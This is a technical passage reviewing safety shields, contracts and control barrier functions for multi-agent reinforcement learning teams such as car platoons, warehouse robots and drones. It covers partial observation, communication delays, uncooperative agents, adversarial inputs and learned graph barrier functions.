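Local shields are much faster to compute than a central shield because their small models do not grow with the team. For three cars, two of them controlled, and a maximum gap of 200 metres, the computation of a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use a copy of it.

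The guarantees also simplify training. Once no car can hit another from behind, what a car observes depends only on the cars ahead. Cascading learning therefore trains the agents one at a time from front to back. Each agent trains while the cars ahead follow their finished policies, so it learns under the conditions it will meet when deployed. The method requires that no agent's influence on others leads back to itself. Each agent minimises only its own cost, so the team's total cost may not be the lowest possible. If every agent finds its unique best policy, though, no change of policies can improve one agent's result without worsening another's.

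For the ten cars, the cost was the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds. Shielded cars that chose randomly among the permitted actions had a cost of 71,871, and a single policy trained to control all the shielded cars did little better. Cascading learning reduced the cost to as little as 26,435. An unshielded team trained with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning algorithm, reached 16,854 in its best run, but only because its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. Many other MAPPO runs had costs above 100,000 because of the penalty for unsafe states.

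The second experiment used a chemical plant with ten storage tanks that feed each other and two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply the consumers must not run dry. One of those two cannot guarantee this alone, because its external supplier delivers less than its consumer may demand. The researchers therefore added a guarantee that no tank would run dry. With this addition, computing the shields took less than a second. The lowest cost was 172 with cascading learning, 291 with MAPPO and 292 with a single shielded policy for the whole plant.

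In both experiments, people wrote the guarantees and chose their order. The paper calls finding them an art and leaves automating it to future work.

### Contract shielding

Adalat and colleagues search for the promises by computer and do not require an order. Their contract contains one promise per agent, written in a fragment of linear temporal logic. A promise can combine facts about the environment, or their negations, using "and", "or", "next" and "weak until". The formula "φ weak until ψ" requires φ to hold until ψ occurs, or forever if ψ never does. "Always φ" is a special case. The fragment cannot express "eventually", so a finite automaton can detect every breach of a promise after finitely many steps.

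The construction then has five steps:

1. **Check that the promises are strong enough.** Every possible sequence of events in which all the agents keep their promises must satisfy the team's safety requirement.
2. **Build the monitors.** An automaton for each promise tracks what has happened so far and enters a bad state, which it never leaves, once nothing can save the promise.
3. **Form the product with the environment.** A product state (s, q₁, …, qₙ) contains the environment's state and the current state of every monitor.
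4. **Compute the safe region W.** A rectangle is a product R₁ × … × Rₙ of nonempty sets of available actions, one for each agent. Start with all product states in W. Remove those in which a monitor is in a bad state, and those with no rectangle whose joint actions all lead back into W under every possible response of the environment. Repeat until nothing changes.
5. **Project.** In every state of W, choose a suitable rectangle, preferring large ones. The set Rᵢ becomes agent i's local mask.

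Adalat and colleagues call a contract certified if it passes step 1 and the team's starting state is in the final W.

At the junction, suppose the second agent promises always to wait and the first agent promises nothing. This contract passes step 1 because the agents cannot both enter if the second always waits. Step 4 removes the states in which the second agent has broken its promise. In the remaining state, the largest rectangle that keeps the promise is {wait, enter} × {wait}, so the first agent may enter. The reverse contract gives the second agent the right of way. Each contract permits only two joint actions because its masks are still independent, but together the two contracts cover all three safe joint actions.

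A single joint action is also a rectangle, with one action per agent, so a state stays in W exactly when at least one joint action is certain to lead back into W. A central controller would apply the same test to the same promises. Requiring a rectangle limits how many actions the masks can permit at once, but it does not shrink the safe region.

### Why the agents may rely on each other

Level-Based Foraging, one of the test environments, has a food item that two agents can pick up only by loading it at the same time. A failed attempt counts as a safety violation, so the agents are safe only if both load or neither does. This is the even-number rule for two agents. Masks that are safe whatever the teammate does never permit loading, so the agents never pick up the food.

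Suppose instead that each agent guarantees that it will never fail a load and will always load when both are next to the food. Each agent can meet its guarantee only if the other does too. In an ordered proof, the first agent would have to meet its guarantee whatever the second did, which it could do only by staying away from the food. Restoring an order requires finding a different division, such as one in which one agent guarantees only that it will load at the right moment and the other takes on the whole safety requirement.

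Circular reasoning is risky because "I keep my promise if you keep yours" remains true when both agents break their promises. Contract shielding avoids the circularity by checking all the promises together, one step at a time. Suppose the team is in W, so no agent has broken a promise yet. Whatever the agents choose from their masks, their joint action lies in the chosen rectangle, and every joint action in that rectangle keeps the team in W. By induction from the starting state, the team never leaves W, no monitor ever reaches its bad state, and all the promises hold. Step 1 then implies that the team is safe. No agent needs to assume anything about the others' future behaviour, because the masks restrict what they can do at each step.

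### Recovering the best safe policy

A second theorem gives a condition under which the masks do not reduce the highest expected reward the team can earn safely. Let π\* be a deterministic policy with the highest expected reward among all safe policies. If some certified contract in the library permits π\*'s actions in every state that π\* reaches, then the best policy available under the library's contracts earns the same expected reward as π\*. This is because π\* is one of the available policies, and every policy that obeys a certified contract is safe, so none can earn more than π\*.

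A deterministic policy uses only one joint action in each state, so one suitable rectangle per state is enough. The independent masks at the junction therefore need not reduce the reward, even though they permit fewer joint actions than a central shield. However, the library must contain a contract with the right rectangles, and the promises must use facts detailed enough to distinguish the relevant actions, such as each agent's last action.

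Nobody knows beforehand which contract that is, so the team tries them out during training. The program treats each certified contract as an arm of a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. It trains the team under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records the average return. After trying every contract once, it picks the one with the highest value of

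μ + β√(log(1 + N)/n),

where μ is the contract's average return, n the number of blocks trained under it, N the total number of blocks (at least 1), and β sets how strongly the program favours contracts that it has tried less often. Older blocks count for less in all these figures, because the agents' policies keep improving.

Since the contract changes only between episodes and every contract in the library has a certificate, the team is also safe during training. The agents must agree on the current contract at the start of each block, but they need no messages within an episode. Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the program finds the best contract.

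### Six environments and fifteen algorithms

The search covers combinations of short formulas, with at most two levels of nesting. The table lists the results for each environment, and its last column shows whether there are masks that satisfy the team's requirement whatever action a teammate takes. Adalat and colleagues call such masks a factorised shield, which differs from a shield for a region.

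| Environment | Safety requirement | Contracts considered | Certified | Factorised shield exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep every gap within limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Flatland (trains) | No train gets stuck in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to load | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector (routing on a grid) | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
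| RWARE (warehouse robots) | Make way for a robot that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | No |

Pressure Plate shows the failures in the last column most clearly. Two agents, the holders, keep doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through both doors to a goal. Until it arrives, the runner must always have a way back. A holder could step off its plate at any time, so a mask that is safe against any teammate action can never let the runner through a door. The certified contract requires both holders to stay on their plates until an agent reaches the goal, and the runner to keep its way back open. The runner's mask can then let it through a door that a holder is keeping open.

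In Connector, an agent with a reserved route cannot stop its teammate from entering that route. None of the agent's actions is safe against every teammate action, so its mask is empty. In the warehouse, an unloaded robot may stand in front of one carrying a requested shelf, and no move by the unloaded robot is safe against every action the loaded robot might take.

The fifteen algorithms include five learners without safety measures, three with a limit on expected cost, five with ordinary shields and two independent learners with contract shields. One of the five with ordinary shields controls the whole team centrally, and the other four use separate, or factorised, shields. Each algorithm had three runs of a million steps per environment, except that those four did not run in Connector and RWARE, where no factorised shields exist. In Pressure Plate, they used stricter masks that always keep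 the runner out of the doors. Adalat and colleagues report the rewards only as curves, which show that learners with contract shields earned more than those with factorised shields wherever the latter existed, and came close to the centrally controlled team with a shield. Excluding the time needed to build the library, training took no longer with contract shields than with factorised ones.

The fifteen algorithms do not include the decomposition of Melcer and colleagues, which is the more demanding comparison. That method does not require each agent's mask to be safe against every possible teammate action. It permits at least one action per agent whenever a central shield exists, and a central shield exists whenever there is a certified contract. The decomposition would therefore also produce nonempty masks in Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, if the agents share the observations it needs.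 Contract shielding may still earn more reward, since it can try several divisions of the right of way while the decomposition fixes one, but the experiments do not compare the two methods' rewards.

### Limits of the contract guarantee

The contract product contains the joint state of the whole team and a monitor for every promise, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Contract shielding needs no central control at run time, but it still requires central computation beforehand. *Compositional Shielding* handled ten cars with speeds from −10 to 20 m/s and gaps of up to 200 metres. Adalat and colleagues based their Car Platoon test on that example but used three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20. None of their six tests has more than three controlled agents.

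The method also requires a finite model that has the same possible next states as the real environment and evaluates every fact in the promises correctly. As with any shield, omitting a possible transition invalidates the safety proof. Including a transition that cannot happen leaves the masks safe but may exclude the best policy.

The library contains only promises that can be expressed in terms the designers supplied. In RWARE, for example, the search could use a predefined fact that is false whenever a robot fails to make way for a loaded one, and the trains had a similar fact for giving way to each other. In Pressure Plate, there were only two candidate contracts. The search therefore chooses and combines promises automatically, but people still define the terms. If no certified contract permits the best safe policy, the theorem about recovering that policy does not apply, and the team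 may end up with a lower reward.

Finally, each agent has to be able to compute its own mask, which depends on the product state, including the positions of teammates and the state of their monitors. Adalat and colleagues require that an agent can work out its mask from the name of the current contract and everything it has observed so far, without needing to know the other agents' masks. The runner in Pressure Plate meets this condition if it can tell which doors the holders are keeping open. If it can't, the contract may still have a certificate, but the runner doesn't know which of its actions the certificate covers.

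## Acting on partial, delayed or false information

A certificate protects an agent only if the agent evaluates the right condition at the right state. The runner in Pressure Plate can't do this without seeing the doors. The information an agent needs at run time depends on the certificate.

| Certificate | Inputs at each step | What fails without them |
|---|---|---|
| Central filter or shield | Every agent's state and proposed action | The controller cannot evaluate the joint condition |
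| Backup-Horizon CBF | A broadcast of the other cars' states and routes | A car computes its budget from the wrong braking path |
| Fixed responsibility shares | Each neighbour's relative position and, for robots with momentum, its relative velocity and braking limit | The agent omits the condition for a neighbour it has not detected |
| Decomposed or contract shield | Enough observations to work out the shield's current state | The agent may use the mask for another state |
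| Shield for partial observation | The agent's own observation, sometimes with a short history | States that look alike may have no safe action in common |

An agent that doesn't know the exact state can still use the certificate if it considers every state consistent with its information and takes only actions that meet the certificate's condition in all of them. Suppose the robot on the track, whose speed cap was half its distance to the wall, knows only that the wall is between 1 and 2 metres away. It must then stay at or below 0.5 m/s. The true state is one of those it considered, so the original proof still applies. But the agent gives up some safe actions, and if it has to consider too many states, there may be no action that meets the condition in all of them.

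### Teams without a shared view

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a cooperative Markov game with two additions. Each agent i has a set of possible observations Ωᵢ, and a function O(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a) gives the probability that the agents observe o₁ to oₙ after the joint action a has led to state s′. At time t, agent i has the local history

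hᵢᵗ = (oᵢ⁰, aᵢ⁰, …, aᵢᵗ⁻¹, oᵢᵗ),

and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢᵗ) may use all of it. The past helps because it rules out states that the current observation leaves open. A robot that saw its neighbour two steps ago knows that the neighbour is still within two cells of that place.

For a single agent, a shield can track the set of states consistent with the history. A finite model has finitely many such sets, so the usual fixed-point loop can run on them instead of on single states. This method doesn't work with several agents, because whether agent 1's move is safe depends on agent 2's move, which depends on what agent 2 has seen. Agent 1 has to infer that from its own history, and agent 2 has to infer what agent 1 has seen in the same way. The histories keep growing, and there may be no finite summary that contains everything the agents need.

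### What no algorithm can decide

*Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001; journal version 2004) considers a system that produces a sequence of events, where each observer records only the events it can see. Afterwards, the observers pool their records and must determine whether the sequence had a certain property. An algorithm can check whether this is always possible for one observer, but the paper proves that the problem is undecidable for two or more, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case.

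Tripakis's *Decentralized Observation Problems* gives an example of a fault that two observers can detect together, but not with any fixed amount of memory. One observer sees only event a and the other sees only event b. Normal behaviour is ab repeated any number of times, and a fault adds extra b's at the end. The observers can detect the fault by comparing how many events each has seen, but these counts can grow without limit.

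Tripakis used the undecidability of joint observation to show that a related control problem is also undecidable. Unlike the observers, who pool their records, the controllers exchange no messages, but one can still signal to another through the system by permitting or blocking an event that the other can see.

*Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2003) examines the computational limits of supervisory control for finite automata. Each controller sees some events and can forbid some events. A controlled system is nonblocking if it can still complete its task from every state it can reach.

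| Do suitable controllers exist? | Status |
|---|---|
| One controller, safe and nonblocking | Decidable |
| Several controllers, safe but allowed to block | Decidable |
| Several nonblocking controllers that must produce exactly a specified behaviour | Decidable |
| Several nonblocking controllers whose behaviour may vary within a specified range | Undecidable, even for two controllers |

*Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) also reports that safety alone is decidable and that safety with nonblocking is not. Controllers that are allowed to block can keep a system safe by forbidding every event they control, but a shield must always leave each agent an action. The decidability result for safety alone therefore does not necessarily extend to shields, even though they enforce only safety.

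*Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) is closer to shielding because every process in its model has to produce an output at each step. For full linear temporal logic, the synthesis problem is decidable exactly when the communication architecture has no information fork. In its simplest form, an information fork is two processes that each receive an input hidden from the other. The paper then restricts the logic to safety formulas that may refer to the current step and the next one. With this restriction, the problem becomes decidable if the processes all receive separate inputs from the environment and don't communicate with each other. It is undecidable if two processes receive separate inputs and a third receives both, as when two robots each watch one aisle and a third watches both. If the formulas can't refer to the next step, the problem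 is decidable for every architecture.

Letting the supervisors exchange additional messages can also restore decidability, as Peled and Schewe show in *Distributed Control Synthesis* for safety and several kinds of liveness.

Limiting the agents' memory also makes the search for a shield finite, and practical shields do this. If each mask depends only on the current observation, or on a history of fixed length, a finite model has only finitely many possible shields. A program could in principle test them all, though this would take far too long for most tasks. If none passed, that would only rule out shields with that much memory.

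### Shields from local observations

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, extend their earlier decomposition to agents that see different things. They start from a central shield and proceed as follows:

1. For each state, list the largest products of individual action sets that the central shield permits. At the junction where only one agent may enter, there are two, one for each way of assigning the right of way.
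2. Choose one product for each state.
3. For each observation an agent can make, find all the states in which it could make that observation. The agent's mask contains only the actions that the chosen products allow it in every one of those states.
4. If any mask is empty, reject the choice and try another.

The joint action is safe because every agent counts the true state among the possible ones. Each agent's action therefore comes from the product chosen for that state, and the central shield permits every joint action in that product.

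Success depends on the choices in step 2. In one example, two agents must choose the same action in state s₀ and opposite actions in state s₁, but only the first agent can tell the states apart. If the products fix the first agent's action, the second has to adapt to a state it can't identify, so its mask is empty. If they fix the second agent's action instead, the first can adapt and the team is safe.

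The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues translate the choices into a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. They note that the search sometimes fails even though a shield exists, and attribute this to undecidability, citing Thistle's *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (2005) and work by Tripakis. For shields with bounded memory, a more direct cause is that the search requires a nonempty mask even in states that a stricter shield would never let the team enter.

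In the hardest test environment, Flashlight, two agents on a grid must move at every step. Each sees only adjacent cells but can switch on a light that, for one step, reveals the other agent if it is within five cells. The light then takes several steps to recharge. The SAT search produced a shield here, but the earlier decomposition and an arbitrary choice in step 2 did not. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds for four of the six settings.

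| Grid and recharge time | Current observation only | With one step of history | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

The longer the agents go without information about each other, the more their masks restrict them. Remembering one step makes a large difference because an agent that has just seen the other can still rule out most positions. On the larger grid, agents using local shields with history earned more reward than agents using the central shield, although the central shield's results varied widely between seeds. To explain a similar result in another environment, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield may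 confuse independent learners, since it permits or forbids the same action depending on things the agent can't see.

In a simpler environment, where agents saw each other only within two cells, the arbitrary choice in step 2 was enough. Agents that are farther apart can't collide in the next step, so every action is allowed in all the states they can't tell apart. Unshielded agents had 113 violations per 100 episodes there, and agents with local shields had none.

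### Following a plan without seeing

Yang and Yoshida study "blind agents" whose observations never change. Each must reach a target on a small grid without occupying the same cell as another agent. A shield based only on the current observation can't distinguish one step from another. But if the agents know their starting positions and agree on a schedule beforehand, each can follow it by counting steps.

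In one method, a person writes a shield process, a short program that can branch or repeat and specifies which states the team may enter next. A compiler turns this program into a finite-state machine for the team, and then into one for each agent. Each agent's machine tracks which states of the team's machine are consistent with the agent's observations, and permits only the actions allowed in all of those states.

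The agent's machine treats every action as permitted in branches where the process has already failed, unless all the branches have failed. A nonempty mask therefore does not by itself prove safety, and the paper gives no general theorem. Yang and Yoshida instead check individual cases with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that can compute the best and worst outcomes over all policies. For the blind agents, the probability of a collision or an empty mask was zero in both.

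In further tests, agents followed random policies on small grids with obstacles. Three unshielded agents on a 4 × 4 grid collided in 96.9% of runs. With a permissive shield and a view of one cell in each direction, none collided, but the shield ran out of permitted actions in 41.4% of runs. With a view of two cells, this fell to 2.2%. A stricter shield never failed in these tests, but it restricted the agents so much that fewer than 1% of runs ended with every agent at its target.

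The zero collision rate therefore doesn't mean that the permissive shield could have protected a real team throughout. A robot whose mask is empty must still do something, even if it only stands still, and another robot may be moving into its cell.

### Delayed data and lost messages

In continuous systems, delay adds uncertainty about where the other agents are now. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 m/s each and receive a measurement of the gap that is 0.1 seconds old. The gap has since shrunk by (2 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.4 metres, so a filter that treats the measurement as current needs 0.4 metres of extra margin. If each robot knows its own current position and only the other's position is out of date, the extra margin is 0.2 metres.

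In general, a delay of τ seconds requires a margin of (v₁ + v₂)τ, where v₁ and v₂ are the robots' highest possible speeds towards each other. The delay includes the time for sensing, transmission and computation. A barrier function that depends on speed also needs an allowance for changes in speed during the delay. At 6 m/s², a car's speed changes by 0.6 m/s in 0.1 seconds.

A fixed margin requires a limit on the delay. *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication* (2025) assumes that agents have linear dynamics and that information from agent j reaches agent i with a fixed worst-case latency ℓⁱʲ, so at time t agent i can use agent j's information only up to time t − ℓⁱʲ. If the delays also satisfy a condition called quadratic invariance, finding the best controller becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve.

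When messages are lost, a robot has to rely on increasingly old data about its neighbour. If it knows its own position, it must allow for another 0.2 metres of movement by the neighbour for every 0.1 seconds without a message. If the two start 2 metres further apart than the required separation, the robot can no longer rule out a violation after one second, even if it stands still.

Fixed responsibility shares give robots that control their velocity directly a simple fallback, which is to stop when they lose contact. A stopped robot uses none of the pair's allowance. The other robot either still receives messages and keeps to its share, or has also lost contact and stops. The pair condition holds in both cases, as long as each robot stops before its information is too old to enforce its share. A central filter lacks this protection because it may let one robot drive fast on the assumption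 that another will move away. Robots with momentum must start braking while their last message still guarantees enough room to stop.

Agents can also decide when to communicate. In *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an agent transmits its state when it predicts that its neighbours will otherwise lack the information they need to stay safe. Suppose a neighbour has 1 metre to spare and the agent can move at 2 m/s. The neighbour needs an update within 0.5 seconds, so if messages take 0.1 seconds to arrive, the agent must send one within 0.4 seconds. The sender may not know that a message was lost, so the receiver's barrier function also has to account for growing uncertainty. Similarly, in *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026), agents reconnect individually when needed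 to keep their estimation error within a set covered by the safety proof.

### Neighbours that come and go

An agent with a limited range can't impose a pair condition on a neighbour it hasn't detected. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026) models the limited range by letting two agents exchange information only when they are less than d_c apart.

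The required d_c depends on how fast the agents can stop. Two robots that approach each other at 4 m/s each, and brake at 2 m/s², each need 4 metres to stop. They must detect each other while the gap between them is at least 8 metres more than the minimum separation, plus an allowance for delay. If they are on a straight track and detect each other with a margin of only 6 metres, they are already outside the certified set, and no filter can maintain the minimum separation.

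Communication links can also switch for other reasons. *Distributed Leader-Follower Consensus for Uncertain Multiagent Systems with Time-Triggered Switching* (2025) claims to prove that agents always avoid each other, their leader and obstacles despite switching networks and bounded disturbances. Designers can also make connectivity itself a safety requirement. Garg and colleagues express it through the Laplacian, a matrix built from the network's links. The network is connected exactly when the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue is positive, so a barrier function can preserve connectivity by keeping that eigenvalue above zero. However, this requirement applies to the whole team and can prevent robots from spreading out when their task calls for it.

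### Agents that do not cooperate

Perfect information doesn't guarantee safety if another agent ignores the agreement. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) gives the condition for its decentralised shields: "Safe as long as all agents follow shield." Responsibility shares also require every agent to comply.

The two robots in the earlier example start at positions 0 and 1.5 on a line, so h = 0.5 initially. They must stay at least 1 metre apart and satisfy u₂ − u₁ ≥ −h. If the right robot ignores its filter and keeps driving left at 1 m/s, a left robot that still relies on equal shares may drive right at up to 0.5h. If it always drives at this limit, the robots are less than 1 metre apart after about 0.45 seconds, even though the left robot has kept to its share throughout.

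If the left robot knows the other's velocity, it can satisfy the whole condition alone, which then becomes u₁ ≤ −1 + h. It must start retreating at 0.5 m/s and speed up towards 1 m/s as h approaches zero. This works only if the robot is fast enough and has room to retreat. With a top speed of 0.8 m/s, after 0.9 seconds it can no longer meet the condition, and a second later it breaks the required distance. If an obstacle prevents it from going beyond position −2, it runs out of room after 2.5 seconds, whatever its top speed. A third robot closing in from behind would also leave it without room.

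To certify safety against any behaviour, the filter must account for the worst action the other agent could take. In this example, the left robot would have to retreat at 0.5 m/s even if the right robot were standing still, since the right robot might start moving. The left robot could stand still only when h was at least 1. A robot that applies this rule to every agent may be unable to move through a crowd. A designer can make the filter less restrictive by assuming the worst case only for outsiders and keeping shares within the team, but then each robot needs a reliable way to tell which agents belong to the team. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses such mixed settings.

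### False observations and messages

An attacker who changes what an agent observes can make the agent's filter certify the wrong state. If the attacker can shift each of two position reports by at most 0.3 metres, the true gap may be up to 0.6 metres smaller than the reported one. An extra margin of 0.6 metres restores the safety proof. If there is no limit on how far the attacker can shift the reports, no fixed margin can guarantee safety.

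Another line of research certifies the learned policy instead of the system's path. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) builds on randomised smoothing. The agent adds random noise to its observation many times and takes the action its policy chooses most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the policy chooses that action with probability at least p > ½, then no change to the observation with Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the agent's action, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.13.

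In practice, p is estimated from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over a team. Mu and colleagues use a statistical procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of issued certificates that are wrong. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the probability that at least one certificate is wrong. They also use a tree search to compute a lower bound on the team's total reward under such perturbations.

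*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against false messages. It assumes that an attacker can arbitrarily change the messages from fewer than half of an agent's teammates. The agent runs its policy on many small random selections of messages and combines the results, for example by taking the median. Suppose the agent receives nine messages, two of them false, and uses every possible pair. Of the 36 pairs, 21 contain only true messages. This is a majority, so the median must lie between the lowest and highest actions that the policy would choose from true messages alone. With groups of three, only 35 of the 84 groups would contain only true messages, so the median would no longer be guaranteed to stay within that range.

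Neither kind of certificate shows that the team avoids dangerous states. If a policy drives into a wall when its observations are correct, smoothing can certify that it will also do so when they are slightly false. Taking the median can turn safe actions into a dangerous one. If some groups of true messages lead the policy to swerve left around an obstacle and others lead it to swerve right, the median can be to drive straight at the obstacle. A certified minimum reward can also permit collisions. If reaching the goal earns 100 points and a collision loses 10, a policy can meet a certified minimum of 85 and still collide in every episode.

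A barrier filter applied after the policy can block such actions, but it also needs state information. If it uses the same observations and messages as the policy, the attacker can compromise both at once, so the filter needs its own bound on the error in those inputs.

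## Learning a certificate and checking it

The filters described so far all need a known barrier function. For robots that set their own velocity, one based on distance is enough, and for cars a designer can build one from the braking manoeuvre. For more complicated machines, there is often no known formula. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) identifies highly nonlinear dynamics and actuator limits as the main difficulties. Sum-of-squares programming can compute barrier functions for polynomial dynamics, but the computation required grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials.

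The drones that Qin and colleagues simulate show why a formula is hard to find. Each has eight state variables: three coordinates, three velocities and two tilt angles. The controller sets how fast the drone tilts, the tilt determines its horizontal acceleration, and the acceleration changes its velocity and then its position. The command first appears in the third derivative of horizontal distance, so a filter based on distance alone places no constraint on the command.

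Researchers therefore train a neural network to act as h. Training needs only sampled states, a rule for labelling them, and a measure of how badly the conditions fail. The trained network is a candidate certificate until someone shows that the conditions hold in every state where the proof requires them.

### Training the policy and its certificate together

Qin and colleagues published the first method that learns a team's policies and barrier functions jointly. It trains both at once because the third barrier condition depends on both. Writing [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0, the safety loss for agent i sums three penalties:

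- [γ − hᵢ]₊ at each sampled initial state,
- [γ + hᵢ]₊ at each sampled dangerous state,
- [γ − dhᵢ/dt − α(hᵢ)]₊ at each sampled state with hᵢ ≥ 0.

Each penalty reaches zero once its condition holds with a margin of γ = 0.01. A further term with weight 0.1 pulls the policy towards a simple controller that drives to the goal and ignores collisions. The program estimates dhᵢ/dt from the change in hᵢ over one simulated step, so the estimate includes the neighbours' motion. It keeps collecting data with the current policies, adding random actions 5% of the time.

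An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of neighbours changes. Qin and colleagues apply the same weights to each neighbour's state to get a list of features for each neighbour, then keep the largest value of each feature across all neighbours. If two neighbours have the features (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), the result is (0.7, 0.9) in either order. A third neighbour can change the values but not the length of the list.

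After training, the agent also uses the learned barrier function to correct the policy's actions. When an action violates the third condition, the agent searches by gradient descent for a small correction that removes the violation. The search stops when it succeeds or reaches its maximum number of iterations, so the agent may still execute an action that violates the condition.

Qin and colleagues trained with 8 drones and tested with up to 1,024. They copied the trained networks to the extra drones and enlarged the area to keep the density similar. The table gives the safety rates.

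| Environment | Correction at test time | 8 drones | 32 drones | 1,024 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Yes | 99.99% | 99.87% | 99.56% |
| Maze | No | 99.99% | 98.69% | 97.41% |
| Tunnel | Yes | 99.98% | 99.88% | 99.46% |
| Tunnel | No | 99.92% | 98.66% | 97.27% |

These rates are the average share of time that a drone keeps the required distance. A drone that comes too close to another for half a second in a 100-second flight scores 99.5%, even if the two collide, so the rates don't show how many drones finished without a collision. The correction was also active more often in larger teams, rising in the maze from 1.5% of steps with 4 drones to 16.6% with 1,024.

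However, the learned method is fast. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, it took about 200 seconds for a run with 32 drones, while the hand-designed backup method of Chen, Singletary and Ames would take 70 hours, at 36 seconds per step.

### A condition that depends on the neighbours' policies

Qin and colleagues' proof of team safety is correct, but agent i's condition depends jointly on its own policy and its neighbours' policies, because dhᵢ/dt includes the neighbours' motion.

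Suppose two robots on a track have each learned to approach the other at no more than h/4, where h is the margin. The margin then shrinks at no more than h/2, which meets the condition with α(h) = 0.5h. An engineer now gives the second robot a new policy that makes it keep driving towards the first at 0.3 m/s. The first robot has not changed, but its condition now fails whenever h is below 1.2 metres. If h starts at 1 metre, it reaches zero in about 2.4 seconds.

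With responsibility shares, the engineer could have compared the new policy with the second robot's written share. A learned barrier function has no written shares, and each agent's part of the agreement exists only in the jointly trained networks. Replacing one policy therefore means rechecking every agent that might interact with it.

Qin and colleagues also prove a bound on generalisation, meaning how well the conditions hold on data that training did not use. Let εᵢ be the probability that a new trajectory violates any of agent i's conditions. If agent i trained on zᵢ independent trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every agent satisfies

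εᵢ ≤ μᵢ [ (log³ zᵢ / γ²) Rᵢ² + log(N log(4b/γ)/δ) / zᵢ ].

Here N is the number of agents, b bounds the values the conditions can take, and Rᵢ measures the networks' flexibility by how well they could fit random labels. The bound applies only if all the conditions hold with margin γ on every training trajectory. It doesn't give a usable number because μᵢ is an unspecified constant.

More importantly, the bound holds only if the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the training data. It does not cover the closed loop, in which the deployed policies determine which states the team visits. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the difference becomes almost negligible by the end of training, since the latest policies generate the latest data. They leave the analysis to future work. Even if they are right about 8 drones, testing with 1,024 drones in a different environment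 changes the distribution.

### When neighbours appear and disappear

A changing set of neighbours can also break the invariance proof. Suppose an agent has h = 0.02 when another agent comes into range. If the extra input lowers the network's output by 0.05, h drops to −0.03 at once. The agent has left the certified set even though no agent acted wrongly, and no limit on dh/dt rules out such a jump.

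Qin and colleagues rely on generalised gradients, which extend the barrier proof to functions with kinks but not to those with jumps. Taking the maximum over neighbours does not prevent jumps. Zhang and colleagues criticise the method for ignoring them, and for treating obstacles and cooperating agents alike.

One line of work represents the team as a graph. Its nodes are the agents and the points where an agent's laser scanner detects an obstacle, and each agent is linked to the nodes within its sensing radius R. A graph neural network processes the links and outputs h, called a graph control barrier function (GCBF). The first version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), proves a safety theorem for a given number of agents. Its method switches between a goal-seeking controller and a learned safe one, which can cause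 deadlocks, and its test-time correction requires agents to exchange their actions.

The later version, GCBF+, has a theorem for teams of any size. It adds two conditions on h:

1. Removing a neighbour at distance R or more leaves h unchanged.
2. The gradient of h with respect to that neighbour's state is zero.

A neighbour's influence therefore grows smoothly from zero as it approaches. The theorem also limits the input to the nearest M nodes, counting the agent itself, where M is large enough to include every neighbour that could fit within range without a collision. While the team is safe, neighbours can enter or leave the input only at distance R. As a result, h remains continuously differentiable along the team's path, and the usual proof applies.

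By the theorem, a team stays safe if it starts with h ≥ 0 for every agent, h is negative whenever an agent is in danger, and the agents' actions always meet the barrier condition and vary smoothly enough with the state. The same function h can work for teams of any size because its input never includes more than M nodes.

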